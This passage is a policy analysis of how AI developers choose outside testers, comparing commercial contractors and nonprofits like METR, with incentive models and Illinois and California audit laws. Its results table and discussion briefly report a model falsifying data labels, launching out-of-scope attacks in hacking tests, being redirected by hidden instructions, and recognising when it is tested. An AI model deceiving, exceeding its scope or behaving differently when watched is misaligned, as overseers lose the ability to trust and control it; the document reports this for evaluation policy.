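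Launch schedules effectively make speed a criterion, though neither the Forum nor OpenAI lists it as one. Brundage and colleagues report that testers rarely get more than a few weeks and often get only days. Companies can work at this pace. Irregular typically takes two or three days, and Apollo tested GPT-6 Astra in three. METR's best-known projects have taken weeks, but they were broader investigations, so they don't show that a nonprofit would be slower at the same test.

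Companies' clearest advantage is capacity. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the specialized nonprofits and government institutes have only a few hundred full-time staff in total. They also note that testers choose projects partly by how risky a system is and how much they expect to learn from it. A nonprofit may therefore turn down a fifth routine retest of the same safeguard that a contractor would gladly do for a fee.

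Some work also needs a wide range of people. Before releasing GPT-4o, OpenAI worked with more than 100 outside red teamers who together spoke 45 languages, according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. A crowdsourced platform could assemble such a group, but a nonprofit with a few dozen staff would struggle to do it alone.

### Reasons developers seldom give

A developer may prefer a contractor because it is easier to control, though no developer is likely to say so publicly. A contractor's client usually defines the job. A developer that wants to know whether one filter blocks requests about explosives can pay for that test alone, and the contractor has little reason to ask about anything else. METR is more likely to ask for a wider scope because it wants to tell the public about the overall risk. A narrow scope may be sensible a week before a launch, but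 it also lets the developer avoid questions it would rather not answer.

Developers demand confidentiality from both types, but a contractor probably has more to lose from a dispute over it. A security firm that argues with a client in public may worry its other clients, while METR might gain respect from its donors by doing the same.

Ownership of the results matters because a successful attack remains useful after the test. A developer can train its next model to refuse a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards), then try the same prompt on every later version. OpenAI checked that jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing no longer worked on GPT-6 Astra. It says red teaming also provides data for developing evaluations.

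A developer can easily buy the right to reuse such material from a contractor. A nonprofit that measures capabilities may want to keep its questions secret so that no developer trains a model on them. A developer that mainly wants material for improving its model will therefore find a contractor more useful.

Contractors such as Irregular can also sell help with fixing the problems they find. METR's findings lead to fixes too, but a developer can't simply pay METR to put ten more people on a problem for another month.

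A developer might prefer a nonprofit because outsiders may find it easier to believe. According to Brundage and colleagues, credible outside scrutiny can help a developer win over cautious business customers and government agencies, compete for contracts, and potentially provide evidence in court that it took reasonable care. A respected company could offer the same benefits, but readers who know little about testers may trust one more if the developer isn't paying it.

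Saving money is a weak motive by itself, since a company that spends billions of dollars on computing has little reason to choose METR to save a few hundred thousand. The developer probably benefits more from being able to tell readers that METR charged no fee.

Working with a prominent nonprofit may also give a developer influence over future standards. OpenAI wants its playbook to inform national and international testing standards. In it, OpenAI praises METR's fixed set of tasks as a fair way to compare models. It also says it asks testers of its models to run at least a baseline through Codex, its coding agent. METR staff helped write the paper by Brundage and colleagues, and METR co-founded the AI Evaluator Forum, which has begun to issue shared standards. If METR adopts a method that OpenAI likes, regulators may later treat that method as normal practice.

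OpenAI's influence on the standards could improve them, since OpenAI knows how to get the best performance from its models. Its advice doesn't look designed to hide danger, because a stronger harness makes a model appear more capable. Its influence also extends to commercial contractors, as OpenAI plans to take part in a white paper Irregular is preparing on running cyber tests safely.

### When a strict tester is worth hiring

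A developer that hires a strict tester gains credibility but takes a greater risk of bad news. The following example illustrates the tradeoff with invented numbers.

Suppose readers think there is a 20% chance that a new model has crossed a danger threshold. A candid tester reports 80% of crossings, and a lenient one reports 40%. Neither raises false alarms.

Out of 1,000 such models, 200 would be dangerous. The candid tester would report 160 of them and miss 40, so 40 of its 840 clean reports would be wrong. The lenient tester would report 80 and miss 120, so 120 of its 920 clean reports would be wrong.

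| | Candid tester | Lenient tester |
|---|---|---|
| Share of real crossings it reports | 80% | 40% |
| Chance of an adverse report | 16% | 8% |
| Chance of a clean report | 84% | 92% |
| Chance that the model is dangerous despite a clean report | 4.8% | 13% |

In general, if p is the chance of danger before the test and d is the share of real crossings that the tester reports, the chance of danger after a clean report is

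p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

A clean report from the candid tester reassures customers more, but that tester is twice as likely to issue an adverse one. The developer's choice depends on how much reassurance its customers want. If a hospital will buy the model once the chance that it is dangerous falls below 15%, a clean report from either tester is enough. The developer would then choose the lenient tester, which gives it a 92% chance of a sale instead of 84%.

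If the hospital wants the chance below 10%, only a clean report from the candid tester is good enough. The developer would then have no reason to hire the lenient tester, because a clean report wouldn't win the sale and an adverse one could still do damage. The candid tester is worth hiring if 84% of the value of the sale is more than 16% of the cost of an adverse report. For a $100 million sale, this means an adverse report must cost the developer less than $525 million. A developer that expects to lose more, perhaps because a delay would let a rival launch first, might prefer no test at all.

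These choices assume that the hospital can tell the two testers apart. Suppose it can't, and half of all developers use each tester. For 2,000 models, the testers would issue 1,760 clean reports, of which 160 would be wrong. The hospital would then estimate a 9.1% chance of danger after any clean report, which is below its 10% limit.

A developer could then make the same sale with either tester, but the lenient one would be half as likely to report a danger, so developers would have a reason to switch to it. Once the lenient tester had more than about 61% of the market, the chance of danger after a clean report would exceed 10%, and the hospital would stop accepting reports from either tester. The candid tester would then lose its value to developers even though it was as strict as before.

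Readers who can't judge individual testers may rely on the labels "company" and "nonprofit". A developer would then have a reason to hire a nonprofit even if a contractor was just as strict, and the contractor would get little commercial benefit from its strictness. A developer's choice on this basis doesn't show which type is more candid.

A veto over publication would also change the developer's choice, because the developer could hire the candid tester, publish the clean reports and block the 16% that were adverse. The clean reports would be as reliable as before, provided the veto didn't lead the tester to soften its judgment. But if a model came out without a report, readers wouldn't know whether nobody had tested it or the tester had found it dangerous. A developer that hires a candid tester but keeps a veto therefore takes much less risk than it seems to.

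### Private testing before public testing

A developer can reduce the risk of an adverse public report by hiring a strict private tester first. In the example, suppose a private red team finds 80% of the dangerous models and the developer repairs the ones found before the public test. Of the 1,000 models, 40 would still be dangerous. A candid public tester would report 32 of these, so the chance of an adverse public report would fall from 16% to 3.2%. Of the public tester's 968 clean reports, 8 (0.8%) would be wrong.

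These figures are too optimistic for real models, because repairs sometimes fail and both teams may miss the same problems. If the private team missed 40 models because their dangers were very hard to find, the public tester would probably catch fewer than 32 of them. The 0.8% figure would then overstate how reliable its clean reports are.

A developer has good reason to use a contractor for private testing, where it wants to find many flaws quickly, have the right to reuse the attacks, and get help with repairs. It also has good reason to use a nonprofit for public evaluation, because it wants a tester that readers trust. Fixing problems before the public evaluation is not dishonest, and it gives the public a safer model, though the public may never learn how many problems the private team found.

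### What the published results show

If developers consistently divided the work this way, contractors' findings would mostly stay private, and the published judgments would come from nonprofits. The outside tests of GPT-6 Astra only partly fit this pattern. The table lists four published results. Irregular's figures are in its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, and the others are in OpenAI's system card for the model.

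| Tester | Type | What it tested | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan | Company | Whether instructions hidden in outside content could redirect the model | An 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attacks would succeed, against 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Apollo Research | PBC | Deception and sabotage | False data labels in 0.17% of baseline runs, against 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| UK AISI | Government body | Whether the model attacked targets outside the scope of simulated hacking tests | Out-of-scope attacks in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access |
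| Irregular | Company | Ability to attack current software and hardware | Solved 86 of 226 challenges, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol |

Three of the four testers are companies, and two of them reported worrying findings. Irregular concluded that offensive use of Astra "could pose meaningful risk to real-world systems". Saying so didn't take much courage, because OpenAI had itself placed the model in its highest category for cyber risk. But a contractor that reported only to its client wouldn't have published the conclusion.

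Apollo's caveat is better evidence of candor, since its main result was favorable to OpenAI. In 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how much reasoning the model did, Apollo found signs that the model recognized it was being tested. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo believed the low rates of misbehavior weren't substantial evidence that the model was aligned. OpenAI printed the caveat in the system card, right after the favorable figures.

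The private part of the work is harder to trace. In its launch overview, OpenAI cites internal and external jailbreak testing, followed by fixes, as part of its evidence that Astra resists misuse better, but it doesn't name the outside testers. Contractors may have done much of this work, but nonprofits test safeguards too. Brundage and colleagues list FAR.AI, a nonprofit, alongside Gray Swan and Haize Labs as specialists in this kind of testing.

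OpenAI didn't distinguish between the types in 2025 either. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), it described METR, Apollo and Pattern Labs (now Irregular) all as independent labs that provide "an additional layer of validation for key risks".

The outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports fit the proposed division better. Anthropic asked two nonprofits, METR and SecureBio, to judge its written arguments publicly. This work depends heavily on credibility because readers can't repeat it. Anthropic's agreement with Accenture may weaken the pattern, since Faculty's work under that agreement will go beyond red teaming.

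### Whether expertise explains the choice

A simpler explanation is that developers hire whoever knows most about each risk. Businesses were paying for security tests long before frontier AI existed, so people with those skills could start companies. Few customers wanted to know whether an AI system might escape human control, so donors paid for much of that research. Companies would then do most of the cyber testing and nonprofits most of the autonomy testing, even if developers had no preference between the two.

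Apollo is the best available test of this explanation, because it kept its specialty when it became a company. OpenAI used Apollo's tests of deceptive behavior for o1, when Apollo was a nonprofit project, and again for GPT-6 Astra, when it was a company. If OpenAI had mainly wanted a nonprofit's name, it would have had a reason to look for a replacement. But Apollo may have kept the reputation it earned as a nonprofit, so OpenAI might not treat a new company the same way.

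Work on biological risk provides some weak evidence on the other side. Faculty tries to break safeguards, while SecureBio's work includes reviewing Anthropic's risk reports. One would expect this division if developers wanted contractors for attacks and nonprofits for public judgments. But it could equally reflect different skills, since a good red teamer isn't necessarily good at judging a long written argument.

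If a developer replaced a frank tester with an equally skilled one that accepted tighter limits on publication, that would be much clearer evidence of other motives. No such case is publicly known.

Developers probably consider only testers with enough expertise, and in a field this small that may leave only one or two. They can choose based on control, credibility and cost only if more than one tester is good enough. As more organizations learn to test frontier models, developers will have more freedom to choose on those grounds.

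## Arrangements that separate payment from choice of tester

A developer can pay for a test without choosing who runs it. If somebody else picks the tester, a contractor has less reason to fear losing the next job over a harsh report. But it may still have other business with the developer, and it will now want to please whoever assigns the work.

### How a pooled fund would work

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* proposes that developers pay by law into a common fund, from which a separate administrator would hire the testers. Only independent verification organizations (IVOs), which an oversight body has approved to check AI systems, could do the work. The arrangement would run as follows:

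1. The oversight body decides which organizations qualify as IVOs, and for what kind of work. An IVO approved for AI tutors in classrooms couldn't automatically test for hacking ability.
2. The administrator charges developers a fee in advance, on a sliding scale that reflects how much testing their models need. A public body approves the fees and the budget.
3. When a model needs testing, the administrator invites bids. Each bidder submits a plan that names the version it would test, its methods and the evidence it would need.
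4. A committee whose members serve fixed terms rejects bids with too little expertise, staff or security, then compares the prices of the rest. If several IVOs are good enough, the work can rotate among them.
5. The developer can object if it can document that the chosen IVO has a conflict of interest or lacks a qualification. It can't pick a replacement.
6. The IVO tests the model. If the developer refuses to hand over evidence, an arbitration authority makes a binding decision.
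7. The administrator pays when the IVO reaches agreed milestones, such as finishing data collection or submitting the report, whatever the IVO found.
8. The oversight body later checks some of the work, including a random selection. An IVO whose conclusions lack support may have to repeat the analysis at its own expense, and can lose its approval.

The fund would also keep a reserve to repeat tests and investigate incidents, and neither the developers nor the original testers could block this work. A second test is one of the few ways to catch a tester who gave up too early and reported that a model was harmless.

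In the earlier example, a harsh report cost a hypothetical tester $160,000 in expected income by lowering its chance of repeat work by 20 percentage points. Under the fund, the developer's displeasure would reduce the tester's income only if the committee took it into account. If developers' complaints lowered the tester's chance of repeat work by 2 percentage points, the expected loss would be $16,000. A bad quality review would be a greater threat to its income, which gives the tester a reason to be thorough.

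The design shares most features of the Gujarat pollution experiment, but the committee would choose testers on merit instead of at random, which gives it more room to favor someone.

METR depends on developers for access but not for fees, so the binding decision on access matters more to it than the payment rule. Under the proposal, an IVO could also report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so a developer couldn't get a clean result by withholding documents.

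The full report would go to the developer and the oversight body, and to a regulator or court if the developer needed to take corrective action. Everyone else would get a short statement of what the IVO tested, the overall result and its limitations. This would be a clear improvement for a contractor that now reports only to its client. But METR might tell the public less than it does now, because its published reviews of Anthropic's risk reports explain its objections at length. The fund could therefore make the two types of tester about equally candid in public, partly by reducing what the nonprofit discloses.

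The proposal would also bar IVOs from selling advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate, a rule borrowed from the Sarbanes-Oxley limits on financial auditors. Like those limits, the rule would restrict Irregular more clearly than Accenture.

The authors may have an interest in the plan. All four are affiliated with Humane Intelligence PBC or Civitaas Insights, and a compulsory fund would bring business to either organization if that organization sells evaluations. Two of them also organize FRAME, a university initiative that provides shared testing methods, and the fund would set aside grants for work of that kind. This doesn't make the design wrong, but it is a reason to look carefully at their wish to extend the scheme from developers to companies that merely use AI, which would create a much larger market for testers.

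### Levies, trusts and regulators' appointments

The proposal draws on existing bodies that industry pays for but doesn't control. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the auditors of US listed companies, is funded by a levy that those companies and securities brokers must pay. Those that refuse face legal action. The SEC oversees the PCAOB's budget.

Meta funds its Oversight Board through an irrevocable trust, so it can't take the money back. The board is an outside body that hears appeals against the company's decisions to remove or keep posts. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* gives the initial funding as $130 million over six years, or about $22 million a year. A legal entity separate from Meta holds the board members' contracts, and ending one requires the trustees' agreement.

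These terms protect an individual member who criticizes Meta, but not the board as a whole, which depends on Meta to add more money. A tester with a similar trust could speak freely in its first year, but by the fifth it would be hoping for a renewal, much like a contractor. A levy avoids this problem because the companies can't stop paying unless they persuade legislators to change the law, which is harder but not impossible.

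The PCAOB is only a partial precedent, because its levy pays for inspecting auditors, while listed companies still choose and pay the auditors themselves. A similar levy in AI could pay for checks on testers without changing who hires them. This might be a sensible first step, since it would help readers tell strict testers from lenient ones.

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority comes closer to separating the choice of reviewer from payment. It can order a financial firm to undergo a review by an outside expert, choose the expert itself and make the firm pay. An AI regulator with this power could appoint Irregular for a cyber assessment and METR for one on autonomy, without setting up a fund. But the authority can also let the firm appoint the reviewer. If an AI regulator did the same, a contractor would again have a reason to please the company.

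Developers could also pool their money voluntarily. Tech Policy Press published a plan for an AI Assessment Fund, in which the Frontier Model Forum would bring its founding members together and provide the first money. Such a fund could start sooner than a levy, especially since the White House has backed a voluntary accord with developers instead of compulsory oversight. It would also keep any single developer from punishing a contractor by withholding its fee. But the Forum is the developers' own body, and a contractor that depended on it would know that every contributor had an interest in reassuring results. Contributors could also leave if they disliked what the fund paid for.

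### Conditions for testers that developers still choose

Testers have also proposed safeguards that do not require a fund. In 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum proposed AEF-1, a set of minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations. According to Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, the conditions cover access to models, pay that depends on the result, and recusal, which means keeping a person with a conflict of interest off an evaluation. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* recommends a recusal rule from work by Stosz and colleagues, which is probably AEF-1 itself. The rule would exclude anyone who owns shares in the developer, or whose immediate family does, from the evaluation.

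Such a rule goes further than METR's general promise to reduce or disclose conflicts, but it covers evaluators' own investments, not their employer's sales. An Accenture evaluator who owned no Anthropic shares could still test Claude, even though Accenture earns money by installing it. A ban on contingent pay doesn't remove a tester's wish for repeat work, because the developer still chooses the tester and decides whether to rehire it. The conditions also don't cover what happens when a developer prefers a tester that hasn't accepted them, and the main commercial testers weren't among the forum's founders.

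Brundage and colleagues address more of these problems. They want mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, standard contract terms that prevent developers from shopping for a favorable auditor, and a waiting period for people who move between developers and auditors. They also call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

Standard terms would help contractors more than nonprofits. If every tester had the same right to publish, a contractor that insisted on it wouldn't lose the job to a firm willing to keep quiet. But a developer could still prefer a tester that interprets doubtful results generously, because a standard contract can't specify every judgment. Waiting periods would reduce the temptation for an evaluator at either type of organization to please a future employer, but would also make experienced people harder to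 recruit.

Brundage and colleagues also propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modeled on the PCAOB, which could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They want companies, donors, investors and insurers to pay for public assessments of how good auditors are. Reliable public ratings would help a strict contractor profit from its strictness. The hospital in the earlier example could accept clean reports only from the candid tester, which would give developers a reason to hire it.

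### What Illinois and California require

Under Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, each large developer must hire its own auditor every year from 2028 and may pay it, so the law doesn't separate payment from choice. The requirement applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. According to the law firm Skadden's summary, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the audit is unique to Illinois, but the law otherwise resembles those of California and New York.

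The developer can't make the auditor's pay depend on the result, and neither may have a "financial interest" in the other. The Illinois General Assembly didn't define that phrase. If it means owning shares, Scale AI couldn't audit Meta, but Accenture could probably audit Anthropic. If it also covers standing to gain a lot from the other company's sales, Accenture might have to decline. Epoch AI, a nonprofit, invests some of its funds in AI stocks, so it couldn't audit a developer whose shares it held.

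The Act's publication rules do more for candor. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a copy and send it to two state authorities. It may remove information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, but it must describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. The report must also include the audit method, the kind of information the auditor saw, and any conflicts of interest among the auditor's staff. A contractor's adverse finding would therefore be much harder to hide than under a typical private contract.

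However, the audit is narrower than a safety test. The auditor checks whether the developer published the required documents, followed its own safety framework and had adequate internal controls. The developer sets the danger thresholds in that framework, so even an honest auditor might report full compliance with a weak framework. The auditor also has to decide which departures from the rules are "material" and belong in the report. A contractor that wants next year's audit could decide that an awkward departure isn't material, and the section on audits doesn't limit how many years in a row a contractor can serve.

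Under California's SB 813, nobody has to hire an IVO, and developers that do can choose which one. The law, which Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for approving IVOs. The final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) allows an IVO to accept payment at reasonable market rates from the company it assesses, provided the payment doesn't depend on the result. The IVO must have no "operational or management dependence" on that company and must reach its conclusions free from the company's control. The agency must also consider how IVOs prevent financial relationships from affecting their judgment.

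Under an earlier version, according to the summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), courts would have presumed that a developer had taken reasonable care if an approved body had certified the model, unless the other side proved otherwise. Certification could have saved a developer a lot of money in a lawsuit, which would have made a lenient certifier very attractive. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case, so developers have less reason to look for a lenient IVO and less reason to hire any IVO.

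AB 1405, the companion law, sets up a registry that AI auditors have to join by 2029. CalMatters' summary of the bill describes a broader test of independence than the one in Illinois. An auditor couldn't take on an audit if a financial, business, employment or other relationship would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity. Accenture's business group for Claude would be an obvious case to examine. Auditors also couldn't negotiate for a job with the company during the audit, or retaliate against their own employees for certain kinds of whistleblowing. The whistleblowing rule could give some protection to a contractor's employee who objects when managers want to soften a report.

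### Whether a donor-funded nonprofit could take part

California's definition of an AI auditor explicitly includes nonprofits, and Illinois doesn't require any particular legal form. Illinois does require auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards and to have experience working with specialists in frontier model safety. METR has the specialists, but it may need an accounting firm's help with the formal audit. Its donors' shares in Anthropic wouldn't obviously disqualify it in Illinois, since the rule concerns the auditor's own financial interest, but the free tokens it receives are harder to classify.

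Paying for the work would be a bigger problem. METR refuses payment from developers, so its donors would have to cover each audit. Suppose an audit needs eight people for six months, and each person costs $500,000 a year. One audit would cost $2 million, and auditing five developers a year would cost $10 million. If METR spread its $71 million in commitments over three years, these audits would use about 42% of each year's money, leaving much less for research. A donor-funded nonprofit could probably afford to audit one developer, but not the whole industry.

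A pooled fund would solve this if METR were willing to take the money. The fees would come from developers, but no developer could decide whether METR received them. METR already accepts public money from the European AI Office, and legally required fees are arguably closer to public money than to a payment from Anthropic. SecureBio, which charges developers for some assessments, would have less reason to hesitate. However, preparing bids takes time, and a tester paid by milestones has to pay salaries before the money arrives. Accenture or a nonprofit with large reserves could manage this easily, but a small nonprofit might struggle.

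### Objections to assigning testers

There may be too few qualified testers for anyone to assign. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) wrote in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the Illinois law describes a profession that doesn't exist. If only three organizations can judge a risk, and one sells services to the developer and another is busy, the committee has only one left to assign. It also can't easily drop that tester for poor work. A guaranteed stream of fees should attract more testers over time, and the proposed fund includes money for training and new entrants, so a shortage would be a reason to introduce assignment gradually. BSA, a trade association for software companies, went further and called California's system premature, partly because the state doesn't generally require private companies to have their AI audited.

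Assignment could also be slow. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* puts the average gap between a leading developer's models at about two months. If bidding took two weeks, selection and objections a week each, and testing three weeks, the process would use seven of those roughly nine weeks, even without a dispute over access. An administrator could avoid most of this delay by assigning a tester to a developer for a fixed term, such as two years, before anyone knows which models the developer will release. The tester would have time to learn the developer's systems, and the developer couldn't end the term early or decide who came next. The Illinois audit has less of a timing problem because it examines a company once a year.

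The most serious objection is capture, in which an official body comes to serve the industry it should be checking. A developer that influenced the administrator could affect everyone's reports, whereas influencing one tester affects only its own. The proposal bars developers and testers from running the fund and requires an annual independent audit of its accounts. It also withholds findings from the administrator so that it can't directly reward favorable ones.

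Some routes to influence remain. Developers could comment on the administrator's requests for bids, and getting a dangerous question left out would help them even if the tester were strict. The oversight body sees the full findings, and its quality reviews affect who gets future work. If developers or politicians captured that body, it could mark down strict testers for poor method. Contractors would feel this pressure more than METR, which could turn down the fund's work and live on donations. Publishing the quality reviews, with the reasons for each, would make such abuse easier to spot.

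Finally, a committee may choose a worse tester than the developer would have. Irregular has spent years building simulations for hacking tests, and a rule against doing other business with developers could exclude it in favor of a less experienced firm. The public gains only if the added candor outweighs the lost skill. Suppose a specialist would find 90% of dangerous models but report only two-thirds of those, or 60% of the total, because it wants more work from the developer. An assigned tester that reported all its findings would do better only if it found more than 60%.

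To limit this loss, the proposal would approve IVOs for specific kinds of work and let several specialists bid together. Developers could also keep choosing their own testers for private red teaming, where leniency matters less. Assignment is most useful for the public verdict that follows, and a committee that assigned testers only for those verdicts would need far fewer of them.
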